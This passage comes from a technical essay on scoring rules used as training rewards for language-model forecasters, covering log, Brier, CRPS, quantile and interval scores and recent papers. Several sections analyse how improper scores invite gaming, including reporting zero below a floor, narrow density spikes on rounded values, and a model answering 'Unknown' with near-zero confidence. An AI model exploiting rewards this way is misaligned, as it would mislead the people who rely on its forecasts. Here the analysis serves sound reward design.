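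Long lists make the distortion worse. Suppose a favorite has a 60% chance and twenty long shots have 2% each. The best report under this score raises the favorite to 81% and gives thirteen of the long shots 0%, although they are as likely as the seven it keeps above zero.

In an appendix to *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues prove that the score is improper, using a floor of 0.1%. They take two outcomes, one with a probability δ below the floor, and show that reporting 1 and 0 gives a higher expected score than reporting the true probabilities, by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). By the calculation above, the incentive to report zero also applies to probabilities above the floor, up to about 0.27%.

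One obvious repair is to raise every low probability to the floor and then divide by the new total. The other is to mix the report with a small share of a uniform forecast before taking the logarithm. The table shows the best report for a question with two outcomes. The uniform share is 2%, which also keeps each probability at 1% or more.

| True probability | Floor only | Floor, then divide by the total | Mix with 2% uniform |
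|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 19.4% |

Dividing by the total makes honest reporting the best strategy again whenever every true probability is at least the floor. A forecaster still has a tiny incentive to report zero for an outcome whose true probability is below the floor. If that probability is 0.5%, reporting zero lowers the expected penalty by 0.00002.

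Mixing distorts nearly every report. A forecaster who believes 2% gets the best expected score by writing 1.0%, so that the mixture comes out at 2%. This is harmless if the designer treats the mixture as the forecast, because the mixture matches the belief whenever the belief is at least 1%. Users who read the number the model wrote see a slightly too extreme forecast.

Turtel and colleagues' clipping of yes-or-no forecasts avoids the main problem, because the cap at 0.999 removes the gain from reporting zero.

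### AlphaBet's reward over all options

The Brier score needs no floor, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main experiments. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. Of these, 383 were yes-or-no questions and 645 had more options, with 5.5 outcomes per event on average. The model forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 3,965 tasks. On each date it searched the news archive, read articles, optionally ran calculations, and wrote a probability for every option. The reward was the negative Brier score over all options, with small deductions for badly formatted answers.

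The tests used events from March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo has 230 events with 7.9 outcomes on average, and FutureX contributed 343 questions.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Top choice correct | FutureX Brier | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
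| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Before training, the model picked the right option on Forecast-Dojo almost twice as often as chance, yet its Brier score was only 0.04 better than a uniform guess. Its choices were informative, but the probabilities it gave them were poor. Its log score was 0.726 worse than the market's, almost the same as the 0.727 gap for a uniform guess. Training cut the model's gap to 0.399, which means that AlphaBet typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did.

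A further experiment showed that most of the improvement came from assigning better probabilities rather than from finding better articles. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. When the same model read both sets of articles, using AlphaBet's instead of the untrained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

These results show that a reward over the whole list works, but not that it works better than separate yes-or-no questions, which Ye and colleagues did not test. They applied Chandak and colleagues' method, which trains a model to give one answer with a confidence, to GLM-4.5-Air. To score the trained model on a full list, they spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. It scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the untrained model, and 0.583 on FutureX, better than the untrained model. But the comparison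 doesn't isolate the effect of scoring a full list, because the model was trained on fixed passages without search tools and Ye and colleagues chose the even spread themselves.

### When the model has to write the list

Polymarket questions come with a list of options, but a question like "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" can be asked without one, so the model has to generate the candidates itself. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions of this kind from news articles. Their model gives one answer and a probability p that it is right, and a second language model checks whether the answer means the same as the true one. The calibration score, written as a reward, is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

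If an answer has a true chance π of being correct and the model gives it probability p, the expected reward is 2πp − p². This peaks at p = π, where it equals π², so the model does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its true chance. The weakness is that unlikely answers earn very little. An answer with a 10% chance earns at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, reports that after training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on 40% of samples. The team then added a separate reward for being correct.

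*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) extended the score to lists. An agent may name up to five outcomes, with probabilities that add up to at most 1, and any outcome it leaves out gets probability zero. The reward is 1 minus the sum of the Brier penalties for the named outcomes and the true one. An agent that names no outcomes scores 0, and one that is certain of a wrong outcome scores −1.

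Their example asks which team will win the Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of Seahawks 0.55, Chiefs 0.25 and 49ers 0.10 earns

1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

A forecast of Chiefs 0.55, Bills 0.20, Seahawks 0.15 and 49ers 0.10 scores −0.075, worse than a blank answer, even though it includes the winner.

Goel and colleagues prove that, for any given set of names, only honest probabilities maximize the expected reward. That reward is Σπ² − Σ(p − π)², summed over the names, where π is the honest probability and p is the reported one. Each extra candidate adds π² if its probability is reported honestly, so a 20% candidate adds 0.04 and a 2% candidate adds 0.0004. Lengthening the list with honest probabilities therefore never lowers the expected reward, but a model gains very little by searching for unlikely candidates. The proof assumes that each named answer matches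 at most one possible outcome, so the program that compares answers has to recognize duplicates.

The probability left over for unnamed outcomes has no penalty of its own. If the designer scored "something else" as an ordinary option, a model could name nobody, put 100% on "something else" and be right every time.

The log score fits open lists less well. A true answer that the model didn't name gets probability zero, so the designer needs a floor. With a floor of 0.01 and no other change, the best policy is to leave out candidates with a chance below about 2.7%.

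In *FutureSim*, agents forecast 330 events from early 2026 while a simulation fed them the news day by day. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ranked the right answer first 25% of the time. Several open-weight models had negative average rewards, so they would have scored higher by making no forecasts. DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by giving probability to answers such as "no new appointment".

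### Three answers with a confidence for each

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, took a different route with a method they call Multi-Answer RL. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write K distinct answers in one response, usually three, and to state a confidence for each. Let cᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be its stated confidence. The reward is

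R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

If answer i has a true chance πᵢ of being correct, it contributes on average

πᵢ − [(pᵢ − πᵢ)² + πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)] / K.

The stated confidence appears only in the squared gap, so the best confidence to state is πᵢ, the chance that this particular answer is correct. The contribution is then ((K − 1)πᵢ + πᵢ²)/K, which rises with πᵢ. For K = 3, an answer with a 40% chance contributes 0.32 and one with a 20% chance contributes 0.15. The Brier term alone would not ensure that likelier answers score higher, because its unavoidable part, πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/K, is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

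When a question has only one correct answer, this reward equals the *FutureSim* reward divided by K, plus a bonus of 1 − 1/K if the correct answer is on the list. The same confidences are optimal under both rewards, but Multi-Answer RL gives the model a much stronger incentive to list the correct answer. Under Multi-Answer RL, adding a 2% candidate to a list of three raises the expected reward by about 0.013. Neither reward directly scores the probability left for unlisted answers, such as the 20% implied by confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

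The experiments covered three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model diagnoses a patient from symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can count as correct. In HotPotQA-Modified, it answers questions that have one correct answer, but some or all of the passages needed to find that answer are missing. In MBPP, it writes short programs, and different programs can solve the same problem. The comparison model was trained to give a single answer with a confidence, and the researchers sampled it three times to get a set of answers. Each cell below gives the comparison model's result first and the Multi-Answer result second.

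| Task | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 1,378, 510 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 1,782, 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 518, 251 |

Models trained to give multiple answers found more correct answers on every task and used less than half the text. Some of the MBPP gain in single-answer accuracy came from the prompt, since the untrained model already reached 37% when asked for several programs.

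On DDXPlus, accuracy fell by 12 points when only the first answer in the set counted. Training without confidences led to a similar fall, from 50% to 42%. This is probably because the reward does not depend on the order of the answers, so training does little to improve the choice between good candidates. The method suits a doctor who wants a list of conditions to rule out, but the single-answer model is better for one who will act on a single diagnosis.

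Calibration also varied by dataset. On DDXPlus, the Brier score for the top answer was 0.24 under both methods. On HotPotQA-Modified, it was worse with three answers (0.22, compared with 0.16). Puri and colleagues attributed this to the model's tendency to make its confidences add up to 1. Fewer than 30% of the sets contained the correct answer, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less. The model could have given lower totals without losing its format reward, which it lost only if the total exceeded 1.

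The habit also reduces the model's expected reward only slightly. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being correct and the model assigns each a probability of one third, it loses about 0.06 in expected reward, while finding the correct answer changes the reward by close to 1. Puri and colleagues suggest that the model kept the habit because it did not explore enough alternatives during training.

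In one of the medical examples, the model's confidences also added up to 1, which made even less sense there. The dataset accepted nine diagnoses for a patient who was coughing up blood. The model answered pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20, and only the last two were among the nine. Each confidence was a separate yes-or-no probability because several diagnoses could be correct at once, so the total had no reason to be 1.

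### Reports that do not add up to 1

The three scores differ in how they treat probabilities that don't sum to 1. Under the log score, a model that may write any numbers up to 1 can write 1 beside every outcome and never receive a penalty, so the designer has to enforce the total. Doubling every number leaves the spherical score unchanged, so it doesn't penalize a wrong total. The Brier regret, Σ(p − q)², is lowest at the true probabilities even when the reported numbers can have any total, so Puri and Goel could let their models leave some probability unassigned.

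When the list is complete, designers usually rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Ye and colleagues change negative numbers to zero and divide the rest by their sum before scoring. They also deduct a third of a point if the original sum is outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05. Rescaling can worsen the Brier score. If a model reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 and the first outcome happens, the score rises from 0.430 to 0.446.

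Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, leave the correction to the model. Their prompt asks for all plausible answers, a "None of the above" option for open-ended questions, and confidences that add up to 1. In training, the reward is −1 if the confidences have any other total. Otherwise it follows Damani and colleagues' formula for the model's final answer, the one with the highest confidence, so the other confidences affect the reward only through the total. This keeps the model from gaming the reward by putting all its probability on "something else", but it also makes the reward insensitive to how the model divides probability among the runners-up.

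Giving probabilities for a whole list of answers improved the model's confidence estimates for its top answer. After Qwen3-4B was trained on multiple-choice questions, those estimates had a Brier score of 0.228, compared with 0.340 for a model that stated only one answer and its confidence. On open-ended questions, the scores were 0.189 and 0.289. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

They also isolated the effect of requiring confidences to add up to 1, using prompts without training. For GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions, dropping the requirement worsened the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.233. Dividing each confidence by the total afterwards improved the score to 0.223, but lowered the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence than an incorrect one from 73% to 67%. That chance was 72% when the model made the numbers add up itself. The smaller Qwen3-4B had a better Brier score with division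 than when it made the numbers add up itself (0.306 against 0.333), but division also made its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

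## Numeric outcomes: scoring the density at the result or the distance from it

Some lists of outcomes have an order, which the log, Brier and spherical scores ignore. Suppose a question offers three inflation bands, "below 2.5%", "2.5 to 3.5%" and "above 3.5%", and the rate comes out at 2.3%. Three forecasters each gave the lowest band a probability of 0.50.

| Report (low, middle, high) | Log | Brier | Ranked probability score |
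|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | **0.250** |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 | **0.375** | 0.313 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The log score can't separate them. The Brier score favors the second forecaster, who spread the remaining probability most evenly. The first forecaster put it all in the band next to the right one, and the *ranked probability score*, which Epstein published in 1969, gives credit for that. It adds up the Brier penalties at the boundaries between bands:

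RPS = Σ (P_k − 1(y ≤ k))²

P_k is the reported probability of band k or any lower band, y is the number of the band that occurred, and the sum leaves out the last band. The second forecaster's cumulative probabilities are 0.50 and 0.75. The score compares both with 1, so the penalty is 0.25 + 0.0625. Like the CRPS, the score is strictly proper because the Brier score is strictly proper at every boundary.

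Simpler ways of crediting near misses can be improper. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes one example, a score that FluSight, a US flu forecasting challenge, used until its 2018/2019 edition. The score was the logarithm of the total probability given to the result's band and a few bands on either side. With three bands and a tolerance of one band, a forecaster who puts all the probability on the middle band gets a perfect score whatever happens.

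*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranked score in a reward for a language model. The model predicts how much faster than the original a rewritten program will run on a graphics processor, giving probabilities for eight bands of speedup. The paper divides the ranked score's sum by 7, so a forecast that puts all its probability one band away from the truth gets a penalty of 1/7, and one that puts it seven bands away gets a penalty of 1. Under the paper's Brier score, both forecasts get a penalty of 1.

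As the bands narrow, the ranked score with each boundary weighted by band width becomes the CRPS, the sum of Brier penalties over all thresholds. The log score becomes the logarithm of the density at the result, apart from a constant that depends only on the band width.

### The case for the density

A forecaster who reports a density f pays −ln f(y) when the result is y. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting gives the penalty as

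½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

In the inflation example, with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.4, the forecast density at a rate of 3.4% is 0.605, which gives a penalty of 0.503. The score is strictly proper, and its regret is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with an integral in place of the sum.

One argument for the log score is that it is local. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Bernardo argued in 1979 that a score should depend only on the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the true value. As with lists of outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property.

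The penalty also depends on the units. Switching from percentage points to basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) turns the density of 0.605 into 0.00605 and raises the penalty by ln 100, or 4.605. Every forecaster's penalty rises by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that the same holds for any strictly monotonic transformation, such as taking logarithms. The transformation divides each forecaster's density at the result by the same slope.

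The log score also penalizes confident misses heavily. Metaculus says it chose log scores for this reason, because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences.

### Metaculus's formula

For a numeric or date question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* bases the score on the log density at the result. The Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat one, is

100 × (ln f(y) − ln b) / 2,

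where higher is better. The formula measures density on a scale where the question's range has length 1, so a flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1. The baseline b is 1 if neither end of the range is open, 0.95 if one is, and 0.9 if both are. This allows a 5% probability beyond each open end. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 by experiment, so that numeric scores would have about the same average as yes-or-no scores.

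Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every density and limits how sharp a forecast can be, which keeps densities between 0.01 and about 35. The best possible score is therefore +183 and the worst is −230. If the result falls above or below the range, Metaculus takes the probability that the forecast placed beyond that end and scores it like a yes-or-no forecast.

Suppose the inflation question's range runs from 1% to 5% with closed ends. The range is 4 percentage points wide, so a density of 0.605 per point becomes 2.42. A rate of 3.4% scores +44. A rate of 4.2%, three standard deviations from the mean, scores −146, and a rate of 5.0% scores −230, the lowest possible.

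The flat layer, like a uniform share mixed into a list, makes the best curve to draw slightly sharper than the forecaster's belief. If the forecaster's true density is q, the best curve is 1.01q − 0.01, or zero where this would be negative.

### The case for the distance

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* credits the CRPS to a 1976 article by Matheson and Winkler. The CRPS has a simple structure that is easier to see when we rewrite its threshold form in terms of distances.

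The distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. If X is a random draw from the forecast, the average distance E|X − y| is therefore the integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that t separates X from y. Let F be the forecast's probability of a value at or below t, and let I be 1(y ≤ t). The probability that t separates X from y is F when I is 0 and 1 − F when I is 1, so it equals F + I − 2FI in both cases.

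A threshold separates two independent draws X and X′ with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of this gives

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ (F + I − 2FI − F + F²) dt = ∫ (F − I)² dt,

because I² = I. The right-hand side is the CRPS.

The first term is the forecast's average distance from the result, and the second is a credit for spread. Without that credit, the best report would be a single number, the median of the forecaster's belief. If the credit were the full average distance between two draws from the forecast, a forecaster could lower the expected penalty without limit by widening the forecast. With half that distance as the credit, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting their actual belief.

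For a normal forecast, let z = (y − μ)/σ, and let Φ and φ be the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal. The closed form is

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π].

The last term is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, because the difference between the draws is normal with standard deviation σ√2. With inflation at 3.4%, the average distance from a draw to the result is 0.467 and the last term is 0.226. Subtracting gives 0.241, the same score we found earlier by adding up thresholds.

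The CRPS gives credit for near misses, a property that *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) calls "sensitivity to distance". Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 3.45% and 3.65%, and another between 1% and 5%. If the rate is 3.4%, the first has the better CRPS, 0.117 against 0.373. The log score reverses the order because the first forecaster put zero density on 3.4% and gets an infinite penalty, while the second gets 1.386.

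Both verdicts are defensible. The first forecast would have been far more useful to someone setting a budget, but it ruled out what happened. Gneiting and Raftery consider sensitivity to distance especially desirable when forecasts have several separate peaks, because the result may then fall just beside one of them.

The CRPS also doesn't require a density. Rainfall forecasts, for example, often put a lump of probability on exactly zero, which a density can't represent without special treatment. The CRPS stays finite for any forecast with a finite mean. If the forecast is a single number, the spread is zero and the score becomes the absolute error, in the same unit as the result. A designer can therefore directly compare a model that gives one figure with a model that gives a distribution. Under the log density score, a single figure gets an infinite penalty unless it is exactly right.

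### What happens in the tails

The table compares the penalties for a normal forecast with standard deviation 1. It also shows a second forecast, which puts 99% of the probability on this curve and 1% on a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation 5.

| Distance of the result from the mean | Log, normal | Log, with 1% wide | CRPS, normal | CRPS, with 1% wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
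| 3 | 5.42 | 5.29 | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 7.85 | 5.44 | 5.41 |

Including the wide component worsens the log score by less than 0.01 when the result is at the center and improves it by 11 when the result is six standard deviations from the center. It barely changes the CRPS in either case.

Suppose the second forecast is the true distribution, but a model reports the plain normal curve and so misses the 1% of cases in which the uncertainty is five times as large. Its log regret is 0.077, about a quarter of the log regret for doubling the standard deviation when the truth is normal. Its CRPS regret is 0.00007, less than a thousandth of the CRPS regret for the same doubling. Both scores are strictly proper, but training on the CRPS would barely penalize a model for missing these rare cases.

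*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also warns that the CRPS can be lenient towards extreme errors. The threshold-weighted CRPS can give more weight to thresholds in the tail, which strengthens the incentive to forecast the tail well, but the designer must decide in advance which tail matters. In *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models that predict values in data tables, Landsgesell and Knoll (2026) instead compute several proper scores, including a weighted CRPS. They argue that the usual measures of average error often hide poor performance in the tails.

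The log score's severity also has a drawback, because one bad miss can decide a comparison. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) gives an example with two models and two quantities. Both models center their forecasts for the first quantity exactly on the result, but the first model's standard deviation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.1. Both miss the second quantity by more than five standard deviations, the first model slightly more badly.

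| | Model 1, log | Model 2, log | Model 1, CRPS | Model 2, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | −3.69 | −1.38 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Second quantity | 16.5 | 14.15 | 4.05 | 3.92 |

The second model wins under both scores, although the first was ten times as precise on the first quantity and nearly as good on the second. Under the log score, the first model's lead of 2.31 on the first quantity is slightly smaller than its loss of about 2.36 on the second. Under the CRPS, the first quantity barely affects the result because the numbers involved are so small.

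Bolin and Wallin note that the log penalty grows with the square of the miss for a normal forecast, but only in proportion to the miss for a Laplace forecast, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. A model can therefore avoid enormous log penalties by reporting heavier tails, and it should do so if it treats large surprises as possible.

Designers who want a numeric reward with a fixed limit can replace every distance in the CRPS with the smaller of that distance and a constant c. Bolin and Wallin prove that the score remains proper. The penalty then never exceeds c, but the score becomes even less sensitive to the tails. FluSight instead capped the log penalty itself at 10, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that this made the score improper.

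### Spikes on round numbers

Density scores can be exploited when results can take only certain values. Statistical agencies usually publish inflation to one decimal place, so the result might be 3.4 but not 3.4137. A forecaster can take advantage of this by putting a very narrow block of probability on each publishable value and none in between.

A forecaster who knows only that inflation will be one of the 41 values from 1.0 to 5.0 can give each value an equal share of the probability, in a block one-millionth of a percentage point wide. The density at the result is then about 24,400, and the log penalty is −10.1, compared with 0.503 for the honest bell curve when the rate is 3.4%. Each tenfold narrowing of the blocks lowers the penalty by another 2.3, without limit.

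The theorem that the log score is strictly proper doesn't apply to a rate rounded to one decimal place, because a rounded rate has no density and the forecaster therefore has no true curve to report. Gneiting and Raftery describe how this problem appeared in a 2005 competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. They suggest either scoring the cumulative distribution or treating the possible values as a list of discrete outcomes.

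Scoring the possible results as a list of separate outcomes ranks the forecasts correctly again. The bell curve assigns a probability of 0.0605 to rates between 3.35% and 3.45%, for a log penalty of 2.81, while the uninformed forecaster assigns 1/41, for a penalty of 3.71. Metaculus scores its discrete questions this way, with a minimum probability of 0.01 divided by the number of possible outcomes in the range. On its other questions, the cap on density limits the score a forecaster can gain from a narrow spike.

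Spikes in a forecast can reflect real knowledge. Central banks usually move their policy rates in quarter points, and a forecaster who knows this should use it. But the density score rewards making the spikes narrow far more than knowing which value will occur. The CRPS gives only a small reward for spikes. If the bell curve describes inflation before rounding, moving its probability onto the published values lowers the expected CRPS by only about 0.0006 percentage points.

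Training makes the loophole more serious because it reinforces whichever reports score higher. When a question has a whole number as its answer, such as Mantic's question about vessels in the Persian Gulf, a designer who uses the log score should score the probability of each count or limit the density.

### Large quantities dominate an average CRPS

The CRPS has the opposite weakness, in that its size depends on the unit of measurement. For an honest normal forecast, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The expected penalty is therefore 0.226 for an inflation forecast with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and 22.6 for a vessel-count forecast with a standard deviation of 40. A 1% improvement on the vessel question would lower the total penalty by as much as perfect knowledge of inflation. Expressing inflation in basis points would give the two questions equal weight without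 changing either forecast.

Bolin and Wallin make this precise by considering small errors proportional to the true standard deviation, such as placing the mean a tenth of a standard deviation too high. The resulting regret grows in proportion to the standard deviation under the CRPS but doesn't depend on it under the log score, a property they call *local scale invariance*.

Language-model experiments include quantities in very different units. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used a reward based on the CRPS to train models to predict the running time and memory use of programs. The trained models' average errors were 0.011 milliseconds for running time and about 29,100 bytes for memory. If a designer combined such questions in one training set without rescaling, the memory questions would largely determine how training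 changed the model.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards would cancel the units, since multiplying every reward in a group by 1,000 leaves the result unchanged. But Ye and colleagues proved that this division can also change which report training favors. Rescaling the score before training is safer.

Sometimes larger quantities should count more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where local scale invariance would give each person in a small county more weight. The designer has to decide whether to weight questions equally or people equally.

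### Which ways of rescaling keep the score proper

The CRPS stays proper when divided by a number fixed before the forecast, such as the width of the question's range, the population of a county or the typical size of past changes. The divisor can differ between questions because it doesn't change the best report for any of them.

Dividing the penalty by the eventual result makes a scoring rule improper. Suppose a forecaster gives a count equal chances of being 100 or 400. A miss then counts four times as much when the result is 100 as when it is 400, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 80% on 100 and 20% on 400. Bosse and colleagues warn against this kind of scaling, which resembles an ordinary percentage error.

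Dividing by the forecast's own spread is also improper, because a forecaster can make the divisor larger by reporting a wider distribution. Bolin and Wallin's *scaled CRPS* corrects this with a logarithmic charge for spread:

SCRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The table gives expected penalties when the truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the forecaster reports the right mean.

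| Reported standard deviation | CRPS | CRPS divided by the reported standard deviation | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 1.220 | 1.295 |
| 1 | **0.564** | 0.564 | **1.060** |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 1.198 |
| 10 | 2.377 | **0.238** | 1.922 |

The proof that the scaled version is strictly proper takes two steps. Let e(F) be the CRPS that a forecaster would expect if the report F were true, which is half of E|X − X′|. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, the scaled score is CRPS/e(F) + ln e(F). If the truth is Q, the expected CRPS is at least e(Q), so the expected scaled penalty is at least

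e(Q)/e(F) + ln e(F).

This expression has its minimum, 1 + ln e(Q), when e(F) = e(Q). Only an honest report reaches that minimum, because any other report has an expected CRPS strictly above e(Q).

Bolin and Wallin tested the scores on 500 simulated series of 600 observations each, with volatility that changed over time. They measured how often each score picked the correct model over versions with the wrong standard deviation. The scaled CRPS and the log score performed almost identically, while the ordinary CRPS picked the correct model considerably less often.

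Another option is to take the logarithm of both the forecast and the result before computing the CRPS. The score stays strictly proper, because this is equivalent to asking for a forecast of the logarithm. Errors become roughly relative, so a forecast 10% above the result scores about 0.095 whether the result is 50 or 50,000. The method works only for positive numbers, so it doesn't suit inflation, which can be negative. For counts that may be zero, Bosse and colleagues add 1 before taking logarithms.

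Changing the scale can reverse a ranking. If the result is 110, a single-number forecast of 50 has an absolute error of 60 and a forecast of 200 has an error of 90. On the log scale the errors are 0.79 and 0.60, so the second forecast has the smaller error. With the log density score, the choice of scale doesn't matter for comparisons, because transforming the scale doesn't change the differences between forecasters' scores.

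The order of the steps matters because taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS is improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident forecasts scored best under such a rule. The logarithm stretches the differences between small penalties, so a few near-perfect forecasts can make up for many bad ones.

Researchers also divide a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecaster to get a *skill score*. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, but that for the Brier score the incentive to misreport becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues describe using skill scores as established and largely unproblematic.

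They tested the log transformation on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, submitted between March 2021 and December 2022 from seven models. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so they approximated the CRPS. According to the curve they fitted for case forecasts two weeks ahead, the average penalty without a transformation is about 3,000 times as large for a forecast of 100,000 cases as for one of 10. After the log transformation, the two penalties differ by a factor of about 2.

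The log transformation mostly preserved the models' rankings on any single forecast, but it considerably changed their rankings on average scores. Without it, models were penalized most for predicting further growth after cases had peaked. On the log scale, they were penalized more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. The organizers' recommended combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

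## The case for asking for quantiles or an interval

The log score and the CRPS are computed from a whole distribution, so the model has to produce one. Mantic's model used tools to build a mixture of curves. It is simpler to ask for a few quantiles, such as "5%: 2.34, 50%: 3.00, 95%: 3.66", or only for the range from 2.34 to 3.66. A model can write either on one line without choosing a family of curves. With quantiles, it can skew the forecast by putting the median off center.

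People often give a range when they talk about uncertain numbers, and so do language models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027. The model gave about 4.76 million and added, unprompted, a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from many teams for every US state. The numbers varied so much between places and weeks that no single list of bands would have suited them all, so the Hub instead asked each team for 23 quantiles between 1% and 99%, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes.

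The main drawback of quantiles is that they don't specify a full density, which a log score needs. A designer can interpolate between them, but beyond the outermost quantiles the score depends on an assumption about the tails. If a forecaster gives 98% intervals for more than 50 states and territories each week, about one result a week will fall outside them even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

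### A score for one quantile

Let τ be the level of the quantile (0.95 for the 95% quantile), x the reported value and y the result. The quantile score is

QS = 2τ(y − x) if the result is above x,

QS = 2(1 − τ)(x − y) if it is at or below x.

Many authors call this the pinball loss and leave out the 2. With the 2, the score for the median is the absolute error.

At the 95% level, the penalty is 1.9 for each percentage point by which the result exceeds the report and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. The forecaster therefore does best by raising the report until results above it are rare.

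To find exactly where to stop, let Q(x) be the forecaster's probability of a result at or below x. Raising x by a small amount h adds 2(1 − τ)h to the penalty if the result is below x, and saves 2τh if it is above. The slope of the expected penalty is

2(1 − τ)Q(x) − 2τ(1 − Q(x)) = 2(Q(x) − τ).

This is negative when Q(x) is below τ and positive when Q(x) is above τ, so the minimum is at the τ quantile, where Q(x) = τ. The minimum is unique unless the forecaster's distribution has a gap there.

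A score for a single quantile is proper but not strictly proper for the whole distribution, because two different forecasts with the same 95% quantile, for example, get the same score when that quantile is scored. Statisticians call a score *strictly consistent* for a quantity, such as a quantile, if only the true value of that quantity minimizes the expected penalty. The quantity is *elicitable* if such a score exists.

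### From two quantiles to a range

A central 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Let l and u be its ends, and let α be the probability left outside, here 0.1. If the result falls inside, the quantile scores of the two ends are α(y − l) and α(u − y), which add up to α times the width. If the result is above u, the score of the upper end becomes (2 − α)(y − u) instead. Adding the two scores and dividing by α gives the interval score, which Winkler published in 1972:

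IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range).

In the inflation example, the 90% range is 2.34% to 3.66%. A rate of 3.4% falls inside it, so the penalty is only the width, 1.32. A rate of 3.9% is 0.24 above it, so the penalty is 1.32 + 20 × 0.24 = 6.12.

The table compares three ranges for a forecaster who believes the original bell curve, with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.4.

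| Reported range | Width | Chance of a hit | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 to 3.33 | 0.66 | 59% | 2.51 |
| 2.34 to 3.66 | 1.32 | 90% | **1.65** |
| 1.68 to 4.32 | 2.63 | 99.9% | 2.63 |

A reward for hits alone would favor the last range, and a range from minus a million to plus a million would do even better. Rewarding average coverage close to 90% doesn't help much, because a model could give an infinitely wide range on nine questions and a very narrow one on the tenth and still average about 90%.

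Scoring an interval by its width plus a fixed penalty for each miss also fails. Raising the upper end by h adds h to the score and lowers the expected penalty by the fixed penalty times the probability in the added strip. The best interval therefore ends where the density equals 1 divided by the fixed penalty. A penalty of 3.88 makes the 90% interval optimal when the standard deviation is 0.4. When the standard deviation is 0.8, the best interval holds only 75% of the probability, and when it is above about 1.55, the best report is a single point. The interval score avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the size of the miss.

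### Several ranges at once

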